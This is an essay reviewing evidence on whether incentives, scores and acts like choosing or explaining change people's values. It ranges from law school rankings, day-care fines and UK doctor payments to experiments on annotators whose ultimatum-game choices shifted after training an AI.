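If law schools were only responding to incentives, their behaviour should change when the incentives do. A chance to test this came on 16 November 2022, when Yale Law School, first in every U.S. News ranking since 1990, announced that it would stop supplying data. According to TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*, Harvard followed the same day and Berkeley the day after. More than 60 schools eventually joined.

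Lat reports in *The New U.S. News Rankings* that Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers, giving aid to students in need and welcoming working-class students. After 32 years of rankings, leading law schools still criticised them by standards that the formula ignored, which is some evidence that the older values had survived.

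The boycott also served the schools' interests. Yale paid for fellowships in public-interest work, but the formula effectively counted graduates on these fellowships as unemployed, according to ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts*. Correcting this would help Yale's rank. Berkeley's dean, Erwin Chemerinsky, said in Bloomberg Government's *Law School Boycott of U.S. News Ranking Is a Big Nothing Burger* that he hoped to force U.S. News to change its measures. He also admitted that his school might fall in the rankings as a result (TaxProf Blog, 2022). Karen Bravo, dean of a law school in Indiana, said in The Indiana Lawyer's *Rankings revolt* that the most famous schools could refuse because they had money and secure reputations. Their behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary law school would do.

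U.S. News announced in January 2023 that it would still rank the law schools that were boycotting it, using figures they had to give to the American Bar Association. The leading law schools suffered little from their boycott. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) shows Yale and Stanford sharing first place in three successive editions, while Harvard moved from fifth to fourth and then to sixth. Dental schools would be a better test of what happens when a ranking disappears, because their earlier boycott left them unranked.

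But the formula changed a great deal. The Harvard Crimson reported that U.S. News cut the weight of LSAT scores from 11.25% to 5% and of undergraduate grades from 8.75% to 4%. It also gave full credit for many school-funded fellowships and stopped counting spending per student. In a post quoted by TaxProf Blog, the law professor Derek Muller warned that law schools might have lost useful leverage for getting money out of their universities. If so, deans had been using the ranking for their own purposes as well as giving in to it.

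By 2026, employment and bar exam results made up 58% of the formula, and small differences still mattered. Stanford took first place alone that April, and Yale dropped to second. Among 2024 graduates, 98.4% of Stanford's and 96.2% of Yale's were in long-term, full-time work or further study. In a class the size of Yale's, that gap is about five people.

ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* reports that 157 of 198 schools answered the US News survey for the 2026 edition and 41 did not, so some of the boycotters had apparently returned. In surveys by the education company Kaplan, the share of admissions officers who said the rankings had lost some of their prestige was 51% in 2023, 62% in 2025 and 58% in 2026. An officer who believes this can still work just as hard to improve her school's position.

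Scholarships would provide a better test. Once U.S. News more than halved the weight of LSAT scores, schools that had favoured high scorers only for their rank should have moved some money back to students in need. Schools whose staff had come to believe that high scores are what make a law school good would have carried on as before. Rothstein and Yoon (2024), in *Rankings without U.S. News*, wrote that the boycott's long-term effect "remains to be seen", and nobody appears to have published a study of whether schools have changed how they award scholarships. Even if a study found no change, the result would be hard to interpret, because LSAT scores still count towards a school's rank and no school wants to be the first to stop bidding for the best candidates. Yale and Harvard would be little help, since both already gave aid entirely according to need.

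## Targets and scores in institutions, and what remains when they are removed

The U.S. News rankings continued despite law schools' boycott, so nobody knows how deans would behave without them. Other institutions have introduced a fine, a payment or a running count and later withdrawn it. If people then go back to what they did before, they were probably only responding to the incentive. If they don't, the incentive had a lasting effect, though that effect may be a habit or a new belief rather than a new value.

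### A fine for late parents

Day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind whenever a parent was late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten of these centres for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. At the start of week 17, they dropped the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

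| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four other centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall in the four weeks that the researchers kept counting after it ended.

Parents may simply have learned how lenient the manager was. Their contract named no penalty for lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would eventually exclude her child. A small fine suggested that the manager would do nothing worse, and cancelling it didn't make the manager look any stricter. The number of other late parents may also have mattered. A teacher already waiting with three children loses little by waiting with a fourth, so lateness could sustain itself once it was common.

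The paper's title refers to a different explanation, about norms. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour that they should not abuse. The fine turned it into a service with a price, and when the price fell to zero they went on using it. This explanation comes closest to a change of values, but even here a parent might care as much as ever about not exploiting a kind teacher and only have stopped thinking of lateness as exploitation. Gneezy and Rustichini concede that they cannot tell from their data whether new information or a new norm explains the result.

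They later repeated the experiment and recorded each family's behaviour. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) reports that lateness rose again under the fine and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest in families that had often been late from the start. This counts slightly against the idea that the fine weakened the scruples of conscientious parents, since their behaviour changed least.

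A laboratory experiment gives better evidence about what a fine means to people. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid participants in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. In some versions, they also had to pay the partner a fine. The fine made no difference on average, but selfish participants kept the agreement more often when breaking it cost them money, while more generous participants kept it less often. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the generous participants became more likely to do the work. The fine therefore seems to have changed how they saw breaking the agreement, without necessarily making them less considerate, because paying the partner felt like making up for the extra work.

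In 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine also began fining late parents, with the opposite result. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups at the town's 32 children's centres fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents first and explained how lateness affected staff. It also scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income, and kept the right to exclude children. Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, but the town introduced them together, so nobody can say which ones mattered. The threat of exclusion might have been enough, because it gave parents no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen.

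### Payments to family doctors

British general practice provides a much larger test. In 2004 the UK's health service began paying practices for meeting targets on over a hundred indicators, such as the share of heart patients whose blood pressure was under control. These payments made up 20 to 25% of a practice's income at first. In 2014 the health service stopped paying for some of the indicators, but practices' electronic records still showed how they performed on them.

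*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 of the abandoned indicators with six that still earned money, using data from 2,819 English practices. All 12 fell in the first year, while the other six hardly changed. The share of patients with high blood pressure whose records mentioned lifestyle advice fell by 62.3 percentage points, and thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points. All 12 were still down after three years, according to the Jersey Evening Post.

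Lifestyle advice is recorded only if the doctor makes a note of it, whereas laboratory results enter the record automatically. Minchin and colleagues therefore think that doctors recorded less of what they did, but also that patients received less care.

Parents in Haifa kept up their new behaviour after the fine was removed, whereas doctors gave up much of theirs within a year. The fine seems to have changed what lateness meant to parents, while the doctors' effort followed the money. The English doctors may instead have worked as hard as before but moved their time to the indicators that still earned payments. Scotland helps to rule this out as a full explanation, because it abolished the entire scheme in 2016, leaving no paid indicators to move to. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared Scottish practices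 with English ones, which kept the scheme.

| Indicator | Scotland compared with England after three years (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Care plan for patients with serious mental illness | −40.2 |
| Foot check for patients with diabetes | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure under control in patients with hypertension | −13.7 |
| Flu vaccination for heart patients | −3.2 (could be chance) |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients | −1.4 (could be chance) |

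The two largest falls were in items that doctors recorded by ticking a box. Doctors went on prescribing heart drugs almost exactly as before. They had presumably wanted to treat heart disease long before anyone paid them by indicator, but they had not come to value ticking the boxes after twelve years of payments.

A trial in Australia shows how easily such a fall can be blamed on the wrong cause. An earlier project had raised annual chlamydia testing among young patients from 8.2% to 20.1%, partly by paying doctors 5 to 8 Australian dollars per test and giving them quarterly reports on their testing rates. Hocking, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of removing financial incentives and/or audit and feedback*, then randomly assigned the clinics to lose the payments, the reports, both or neither. Testing fell from 20.2% to 11.7% where the payments stopped, but it also fell from 20.6%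 to 14.3% where they continued. After adjusting for differences between the clinics, the researchers estimated that losing the payments lowered testing by 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance. Losing the reports lowered it by 2.6 points. A researcher had delivered each report in person, so the doctors may have tested less because they missed the encouragement or because nobody was watching any more.

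A typical clinic in this trial received only about 800 Australian dollars a year, so the trial is weak evidence about a scheme that supplied a fifth of a practice's income. Its results are still a reason not to assume that every change after a withdrawal was caused by it.

### Blood pressure readings at the payment target

Doctors could also earn their payments without treating anyone differently. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings from other times of the year, and were at the payment target. Since patients' blood pressure has no reason to improve just before a deadline, some doctors may have rounded readings down or repeated the measurement until one met the target.

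Morales and colleagues describe another way to game the target. A practice could record a blood pressure reading as a number, which counted towards its score, or in the written notes, which other doctors could read but which did not affect its payment. A doctor who puts a bad reading in the notes is gaming the target, but she still wants her colleagues to know the patient's real blood pressure, so the target has not replaced her concern for the patient.

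Gaming of this kind also makes the Scottish figures harder to interpret. The scheme counted a missing reading as a failure. Once the payments ended and doctors entered fewer readings, recorded blood pressure control could therefore get much worse even if patients' blood pressure stayed the same.

### Counting shapes, steps and pages

A measure can affect people even when no money depends on it. Etkin (2016), in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, asked 105 students to colour in simple shapes for ten minutes. Some saw a counter that went up by one with each finished shape. They coloured more shapes on average than the others (8.7 compared with 6.9) but rated their enjoyment lower (4.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1), and independent judges found their drawings less creative. Etkin also found more activity and less enjoyment when students wore pedometers for a day, including among those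 who had chosen to see their step counts.

In two further experiments, Etkin took the page count away. People recruited online read a book excerpt for eight minutes, with or without a page counter, and then read for two more minutes without one. Those who had seen the counter read less in the final two minutes, 3.75 pages compared with 4.20. In the other experiment, 66 students could choose to keep reading after the eight minutes. Of those who had been able to check their page count, 27.3% wanted to continue, compared with 48.5% of the rest.

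The result for the 66 students is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to 9 and 16 people in groups of 33. By a standard chi-squared test, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if the counter had no effect, although Etkin reports 4%. Several other differences in enjoyment are close to the usual 5% threshold, so independent replications would be valuable.

If the findings hold up, the page count reduced the pleasure readers already took in reading. This differs from value capture because the readers did not become attached to the count, since they slowed down as soon as it was removed. A measure might therefore weaken an existing value without replacing it, and a researcher who checked only whether people had adopted the measure would miss this. But enjoying a book less for a few minutes in a laboratory is a much smaller change than ceasing to care about reading.

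Etkin also varied what students thought the activity was for. When the instructions described reading as fun, or did not describe it, the page counter reduced enjoyment. When they described it as a useful way to learn, the counter had no clear effect. This may explain why *Living by the numbers*, which reports two experiments with 331 people, found that tracking data increased people's expected motivation to get fit or cut their carbon footprint, since people pursue those goals for the results. Expectations are also a poor guide, because the people Etkin asked predicted that counting their steps would make walking more enjoyable.

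### Whether rewards crowd out motivation

Psychologists and economists use the term crowding out for cases where an outside reason to do something weakens a person's own interest in doing it. Etkin cites a 1973 experiment in which children who had been offered a reward for colouring later coloured less when there was no reward. Deschamps and Pénin describe similar findings about money. Moderate payments reduced how much blood students were willing to give, though larger ones increased it again, and Swiss citizens were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when offered compensation. Gneezy and Rustichini found that students paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an intelligence test did worse than those paid nothing per answer.

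Several of these cases involve small sums, and large penalties usually do reduce the behaviour they punish. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers in Israel and elsewhere ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. The day-care result has also not always been replicated. In online surveys about a similar, imagined day-care centre, respondents said they would be late less often under a fine and would return to their old habits when it ended, though real parents may behave worse than respondents say they would.

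Withdrawing a reward can test for lasting damage. If the reward has destroyed people's own motivation, they should do less after it ends than they did before it began. *The Theory of Value‐Based Payment Incentives and Their Application to Health Care* points out that a mere return to the starting level is not evidence of crowding out. Haifa's parents ended up worse than they began, but even the Australian clinics that lost their payments were still testing more patients than before the first project.

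In Britain, whether paying for better care and then stopping appears to do lasting damage depends on which indicators and years are compared. Ho and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and measured each change against the trend before it. A typical indicator gained 6.1 points in the year after payments began and lost 10.7 in the year after they ended, but these two figures mostly come from different indicators. Among indicators with data for both stages, the typical gain after one year was 3.8 points and the typical loss was 3.9. After three years the gain had shrunk to 1.4, while the loss was still 3.9. Some crowding out could explain that gap, but so could the assumption, used to calculate the gain, that care would have kept improving at its earlier pace without the payments.

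Direct evidence about motivation is scarce. A literature review in *Discontinuation of performance-based financing in primary health care* describes a study in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where health workers who had lost performance payments were less motivated than workers who had never received them. They may have lost interest in the work or resented the pay cut. The same review reports that American veterans' hospitals kept up their improvements in treating heart attacks and pneumonia for up to three years after payments stopped, perhaps because staff had adopted new standards of care.

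### When people take a measure to heart

One plausible condition is public display, because a published score gives people a reputation to protect, as it does for law schools, but this is still a conjecture. The British scheme both published practices' results and paid for them, so researchers cannot tell from it what publicity does alone. The Australian trial tested feedback separately, but its reports were private and helped sustain testing only while doctors kept receiving them. To find out whether people had adopted a public score as their own standard, researchers would have to see what they did after publication stopped.

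People may also adopt a measure more readily when they see it as a sign of what sort of person they are. A forester might take pride in straight rows of trees as the mark of a good forester, while a fine for lateness gives a parent nothing to be proud of. Kornhauser and colleagues showed that people's social outlook affects how they respond to a fine, but they did not test whether a measure lasts longer when it flatters someone's identity, so this too is conjecture.

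The length of exposure seems to matter less than one might expect. The British payments had been running for a decade by 2014, although some indicators may have been newer, and doctors' recording still fell sharply within a year. Parents in Haifa settled into their new behaviour within about a month. No study here varied the length of exposure while keeping everything else the same, so the comparison only shows that long exposure alone is not enough to make a change last. Short follow-ups can also make a temporary habit look permanent. In a Swiss trial of payments for diabetes care, which Meier, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) describe in *Long-Term Effects of Financial Incentives for General Practitioners on Quality Indicators*, the share of patients who met the blood pressure target kept rising for six months after the payments ended, then fell by about three percentage points in the next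 six months.

The lack of a rival standard has more support as an explanation, though most of it is indirect. Doctors had a standard of good treatment from their training and clinical guidelines, and their prescribing barely changed when the payments stopped. The contract in Haifa gave parents no guidance on what lateness meant, so they could take its meaning from the fine. In Asnières the town explained how lateness harmed staff, and lateness fell. But one of Etkin's experiments is evidence against this explanation. Reminding students that people read for pleasure gave them a standard other than the page count, and the counter still reduced their enjoyment, from 5.7 to 5.0. A day-care experiment could test the idea properly if some centres announced only the fine, others also explained how lateness affected the teachers, and researchers kept counting late parents for a year after both groups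 had dropped the fine.

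## Laboratory experiments on being asked, choosing and explaining

Rankings, fines and payments pressure people to care about a score. Value specification often involves no such pressure, since people only answer questions, choose between options and explain their choices. If these acts change people's values, a reflexive effect could begin before a developer trains a model. Psychologists have tested all three in controlled experiments, which can rule out explanations that historical and field evidence cannot.

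### Being asked

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would do something socially desirable and asked others nothing. According to *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016), 31% of those who made a prediction later reported doing it, compared with 4% of the rest. Asking about undesirable acts had the opposite effect, with 40% of those who made a prediction reporting the act, compared with 68% of the rest. Psychologists now use the term question-behaviour effect for any change in behaviour caused by asking people about it.

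Later studies mostly found much smaller effects. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, pooled 116 tests on nearly 55,000 people and found an average effect of 0.24, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If half of a group would get a flu vaccination without any question, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 60%. The estimate fell to 0.15 when they adjusted for unfavourable results that were probably never published. The effect was also larger in laboratory studies (0.38) than in others (0.17). Nearly all the laboratory studies measured behaviour immediately, so part of this difference may arise because the effect fades with time.

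Wilding and colleagues pooled 94 tests and got a smaller average, 0.14. They also graded each test for risk of bias, which covers faults such as poor randomisation and missing results. The 27 tests at low risk averaged 0.07, which would raise the vaccination share in the example from 50% to about 53%. The other 67 averaged 0.20. For seven studies, they could calculate the effect in two ways. It was 0.08 when they counted everyone assigned to a group and 0.42 when they counted only those who completed the questionnaires. People who fill in a questionnaire about vaccination are probably keener on it to begin with.

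*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 43 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.06, or 0.07 among those at low risk of bias. Even these figures may be too high. Registering a trial's plans in advance makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards, and researchers had done this in only six of the trials. Those six included more than half of all the participants, and their average effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. In the largest, about 20,000 people in the UK received a questionnaire about bowel cancer screening along with a letter, and a similar number received only the letter. The questionnaire did not increase screening.

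Even when questions change behaviour, they may leave values unchanged. One explanation is that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, which makes the person more likely to act on it. In some studies, questions encouraged people who liked the idea of a behaviour and discouraged those who disliked it, which fits this explanation well. In research on blood donation, a questionnaire worked on experienced donors but not on new ones. It may have reminded experienced donors to book an appointment without making them care more about giving blood. However, when Wood and colleagues compared results across studies, they found little support for this explanation or its main rivals.

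Another difference is that most of these studies asked people to predict their own behaviour or state their intentions, while an annotator judges how a model should behave. Her judgment doesn't commit her to doing anything, so it seems less likely to affect what she does next.

### Choosing

Annotation looks more like the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the item they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has turned down an attractive painting can reduce the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so attractive.

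For more than 50 years psychologists treated this pattern as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, proved that it can appear even when nobody's preferences have changed. The proof assumes only that people's ratings are somewhat imprecise and that people tend to choose what they like.

Suppose a woman's real liking for two albums is 6 and 8 out of 10, but her ratings are often a point too high or too low, and she first rates both albums 7. When an experimenter offers her one of them, she will probably take the one she likes more, because she has a preference that her first ratings didn't show. If she does, and then rates both again, the album she took will on average gain a point and the other will lose one, although her liking for both hasn't changed. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in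 the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated thousands of experiments on imaginary people with fixed preferences and got the pattern that dissonance theory predicts.

The same problem affects an experiment on four-year-olds. Children chose between two items they had seemed to like equally, which we can call A and B, and then between the rejected item and a third one, C. They took the rejected item only 37% of the time, and the researchers concluded that turning it down had made them like it less. But a child can rank three items in six ways, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of the three orders that put A ahead of B:

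| Order of preference | Choice between B and C |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| C, A, B | C |

If the three orders are equally common, children whose preferences never change will take B a third of the time, which is close to what the researchers observed.

To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen had some participants rate art prints twice before choosing between them. In the second rating, the prints they later chose rose relative to the ones they later rejected, a change that choosing could not have caused. Researchers can subtract this change from the one they find when people choose after the first rating and before the second. In Chen and Risen's first experiment, no effect remained after the subtraction. In their second, which made the choice more important to participants, the remaining effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

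Later studies make a better case that choosing does change preferences. Izuma and Murayama pooled four experiments that had dealt with the problem and found an effect of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the traditional design. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies that corrected for it, with 2,191 participants. They found an effect of 0.40, with a margin of error from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that unpublished failures had inflated it.

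One corrected design removes the link between choice and existing preference. For *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names would flash by too fast to read. The screen actually showed nonsense letters, so the choice could not reflect what participants liked. Their ratings still rose for the destination they believed they had picked, but not when a computer made the choice. The result is not very secure, because it is statistically significant only by a lenient test, as Izuma and Murayama point out.

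A larger experiment with real money found no effect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, gave participants eight choices in which one lottery was plainly better. One lottery, for example, paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants saw such a lottery next to a slightly worse version, perhaps with a top prize 20p lower, and so chose it. Others saw it next to a slightly better version and so rejected it. Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a quite different one, such as one that paid £3.70 with a 38% chance and £1.70 otherwise.

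If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had chosen the original lotteries should have picked them more often the second time than those who had rejected them. The averages were 6.05 and 6.02 of the eight pairs. The researchers had registered their plan beforehand, and the main analysis included 586 people, enough to detect quite a small effect.

This result is compatible with the 43 corrected studies because Alós-Ferrer and Granic avoided choices that involved a trade-off. Someone who takes £4.70 over £4.50 gives up nothing and has nothing to justify. An annotator who must choose between a warm answer and a brisk one gives something up, so the free-choice studies are a better guide to annotation. But people in those studies often choose something for themselves. Chen and Risen's participants knew they would take home a poster of one of the prints they chose, whereas an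 annotator gets neither answer.

These experiments also measure how much people like the particular things they chose. A woman who comes to like one jazz album more has not necessarily come to like jazz more. An annotator's values would change only if her choices affected her view of warm answers in general, including ones she had never seen. Having her rate the same items again can't detect that.

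### Explaining

Some projects also ask people to justify their judgments, as OpenAI did in its consultation. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) tested how this affects preferences by asking 49 students to rate strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated them. In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses, and those who analysed their reasons moved away from expert opinion.

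Disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't necessarily a mistake, and the first experiment was small. People's later satisfaction with a choice is better evidence of whether thinking about reasons did any harm. In an experiment by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), people evaluated posters and picked one to take home. Those who first thought about their reasons tended to pick a different type of poster from the others, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it. The researchers suggest that people focus on features that are easy to put into words, even if these had little to do with their original liking. A joke on a poster is easier to describe than the appeal of a painting's colours. The researchers accept that a view someone has thought through may be better informed. In this experiment, though, people seem to have gone back to their original preferences and no longer much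 wanted the poster they had chosen.

Gregory Maio and James Olson applied the idea to values in experiments published in 1998. They suspected that many values are truisms, which nearly everyone accepts and few have had to defend. When asked to analyse their reasons for holding a value, people changed their ratings of its importance. Of the laboratory findings here, this comes closest to supporting the claim that specifying values changes them. But a changed rating is only a change in what people express. Someone who struggles to say why honesty matters may rate it lower and remain just as truthful.

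For AI developers, the more immediate risk is that a consultation records people's values inaccurately, even if it doesn't change them. If participants favour whatever they can easily defend, their rankings may give too much weight to qualities such as accuracy or balance and too little to tone or tact. The developer would then train a model on preferences that the same people might not have a few weeks later.

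### Preferences that people construct on the spot

Psychologists often explain findings like these by saying that people construct preferences when they need them. The idea owes much to Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who in the early 1970s asked people about pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet offered a good chance of a small prize and the other a poor chance of a large one. Many people chose the bet with the good chance but demanded a higher price to give up the other. If they had been reporting a preference they already held, they should have ranked the bets the same way both times. Choosing seems to draw attention to the odds, and pricing to the size of the prize.

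Constructed preferences can account for much of how choosing and explaining affect what people prefer. A person with only a vague idea of how much she likes two albums works out an answer by thinking about them, and having to pick one or give reasons affects what she thinks about. This account also fits the lottery experiment, since people comparing £4.70 with £4.50 have nothing to work out. It fits the question-behaviour effect less well, because regular blood donors presumably know what they think about giving blood.

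Constructing an answer does not necessarily give someone a lasting value. The answer depends on what came to mind at the time, and a different question, mood or set of options will bring other things to mind. This may be one reason annotators sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments.

A constructed answer can last if people remember it and treat it as evidence about themselves. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe a shopper who can't remember whether she likes a shampoo but does remember buying it. She has forgotten that she was in a hurry or that it was on special offer, so she concludes that she must have had a good reason and buys it again. Similarly, an annotator who remembers favouring supportive answers all week could conclude that she values support, when she was following the guidelines. But she would have to remember her choices and forget the instructions, which is hard while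 she still works under them.

### Size and duration

| | What changed | Size of the effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked | Whether people did what the question was about | 0.07 at low risk of bias; about zero in preregistered health trials | Usually fades, though one study of blood donors found an effect up to a year later |
| Choosing | How much people liked the items | 0.40 in corrected studies | Partly fades within one session; evidence for years is weak |
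| Explaining | Ratings and choices | No pooled estimate here | For posters, the original liking seems to have returned within three weeks |

Choosing has the largest well-supported effect in the table, but the 0.40 measures a change in ratings and the 0.07 a change in behaviour. Rating an album slightly higher on a slider takes almost no effort, whereas attending a screening appointment takes up a morning. A small effect on behaviour could therefore matter more than a larger one on ratings. Researchers would need to find out whether people who rate an album higher after choosing it would also pay more for it or keep it longer.

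The claim that choosing has effects for years comes from a follow-up to the research on holiday destinations. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports that people still rated destinations higher three years after choosing them, but only if they had made the choice themselves. Izuma and Murayama raise two doubts. The researchers estimated the false effect from choices that people made at the end of the three years, which may have differed from the original ones in how erratic they were. The researchers also did not report a significant difference between the real and false effects after three years.

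At the other extreme, Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, measured preferences while people were still choosing. Their 178 participants rated snacks on a 100-point scale, chose between pairs and rated the snacks again. Two of the three groups also gave ratings at the moment of choice. At that moment, the gap between the chosen and rejected snacks had widened by 4.0 points in one of these groups and 6.5 in the other. By the final ratings, in the same session, the gap was only about 2 points wider than at first in both groups.

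Lee and Holyoak think people exaggerate the difference between two options to decide, and then drop most of the exaggeration. The figure of 6.5 may be too high, however, because that group chose by rating the options and so had to give them different ratings. Lee and Holyoak also cite studies in which similar changes shrank within 15 minutes when people did other tasks in between, or over about ten days.

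The formal models lacked measurements like these. In the snack experiment, half to two-thirds of the change disappeared within one session, much faster than the 4% recovery per round in the illustration of the doctor and her hospital's rating form, though a preference between two snacks is presumably easier to move in either direction than a doctor's concern for tact. The remaining 2 points matter more for someone who does this work every day. If they disappear overnight, an annotator starts each day with the preferences she had before, but if they remain and carry over to new answers of the same kind, a change too small to notice in one session could become substantial over months.

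## Experiments with people whose answers train an AI

An annotator knows that a model will learn from her choices, whereas the people who rated snacks and chose between lotteries had no reason to think that anyone would learn from theirs. She may therefore pick the answer she thinks a model should give over the one she would have given herself, and she may keep choosing this way after she stops annotating. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis looked for both effects in a game about dividing money.

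### Refusing money to teach an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to refuse offers below about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, asked 213 people to respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10. Each proposal gave the participant between $1 and $6. Half the proposals came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, but did not say how the AI would learn. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder. The researchers told the other 103 participants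 nothing about training.

The people training an AI refused more of the unfair offers ($3 or less). They might have done so to earn more later, since a fairer AI would offer them more. To test this, a second experiment added a group who were told that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group refused about as many unfair offers as the people who expected to face the AI they had trained.

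The table compares each group with people who heard nothing about training. The effect sizes are rough calculations from the paper's test results and use the same scale as the pooled estimates for being asked (0.07) and choosing (0.40).

| Who would face the trained AI | People training it | People in the comparison group | Increase in refusals of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 110 | 103 | 0.36 |
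| The participant (second experiment) | 127 | 101 | 0.62 |
| Other people (second experiment) | 107 | 101 | 0.69 |

The first two rows describe the same instructions, so the gap between 0.36 and 0.62 gives some idea of how uncertain these figures are. In the second experiment, the people training an AI also refused more $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair.

Refusing an offer cost participants little, however. Their bonus was 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round was picked, and a little over half a cent on average. Turning down an unfair offer never cost more than 15 cents in these two experiments, although WashU's news story, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, says that fairness could cost players "a few bucks". Treiman and colleagues accept that people might behave differently with more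 money at stake.

The full results came a year later in Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, which reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. People again refused unfair offers more often when they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the effect remained in one experiment where the researchers removed the webcam picture in case it made people feel watched. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, says the results were much the same when participants learned that nobody in the study would ever face the AI.

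Participants could play the game again two or three days later, and this time the researchers told everyone that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained an AI the first time still refused more unfair offers than those who had not, so a task of about five minutes had changed how people played days later.

### Habit, norm or changed value

Treiman and colleagues call the lasting change a habit. Habits usually take more than 24 repetitions to form, but participants did return to exactly the same game, where a habit would show. Participants may instead have remembered refusing low offers and concluded that they were the sort of person who does so. Both explanations predict a smaller effect in a game that looked different, such as one about contributing to a shared fund. The researchers used only the ultimatum game, so their results don't show whether the change would appear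 in a new setting.

The instructions may also have changed what people thought they were deciding. Someone playing for herself asks whether she wants the $2, but someone training an AI may ask whether anybody ought to make such an offer and, after asking this 24 times, may keep asking it in the second session. This resembles the explanation that the Haifa fine changed norms. The participant may care about fairness as much as before, but now see the game as a matter of fairness.

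If her values had changed, she would now care more about fairness itself. People's attitudes to unequal splits seem open to influence. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* measured how people responded to offers before and after they learned about another person's preferences, and found that they could pick up a dislike of unequal splits even when the inequality favoured them. The offers ranged from 10% to 90% of the money. A person who turns down 90% cannot be angry at getting too little, so her refusal is better evidence that she objects to inequality. The offers in the 2023 experiments stopped at 60%. Repeating the second session with offers of $9 would help show whether people who had trained an AI now cared about equal shares or were only readier to punish a mean proposer.

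Later experiments on deliberation also bear on these explanations. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed the AI's role by having participants train it to respond to offers that they or other participants would make in a later session. If the AI learned to accept low offers, a participant who would be making the offers could later keep most of the money. Accepting unfair offers was therefore more profitable both during training and later, yet people refused them. The researchers conclude that people who train an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation.

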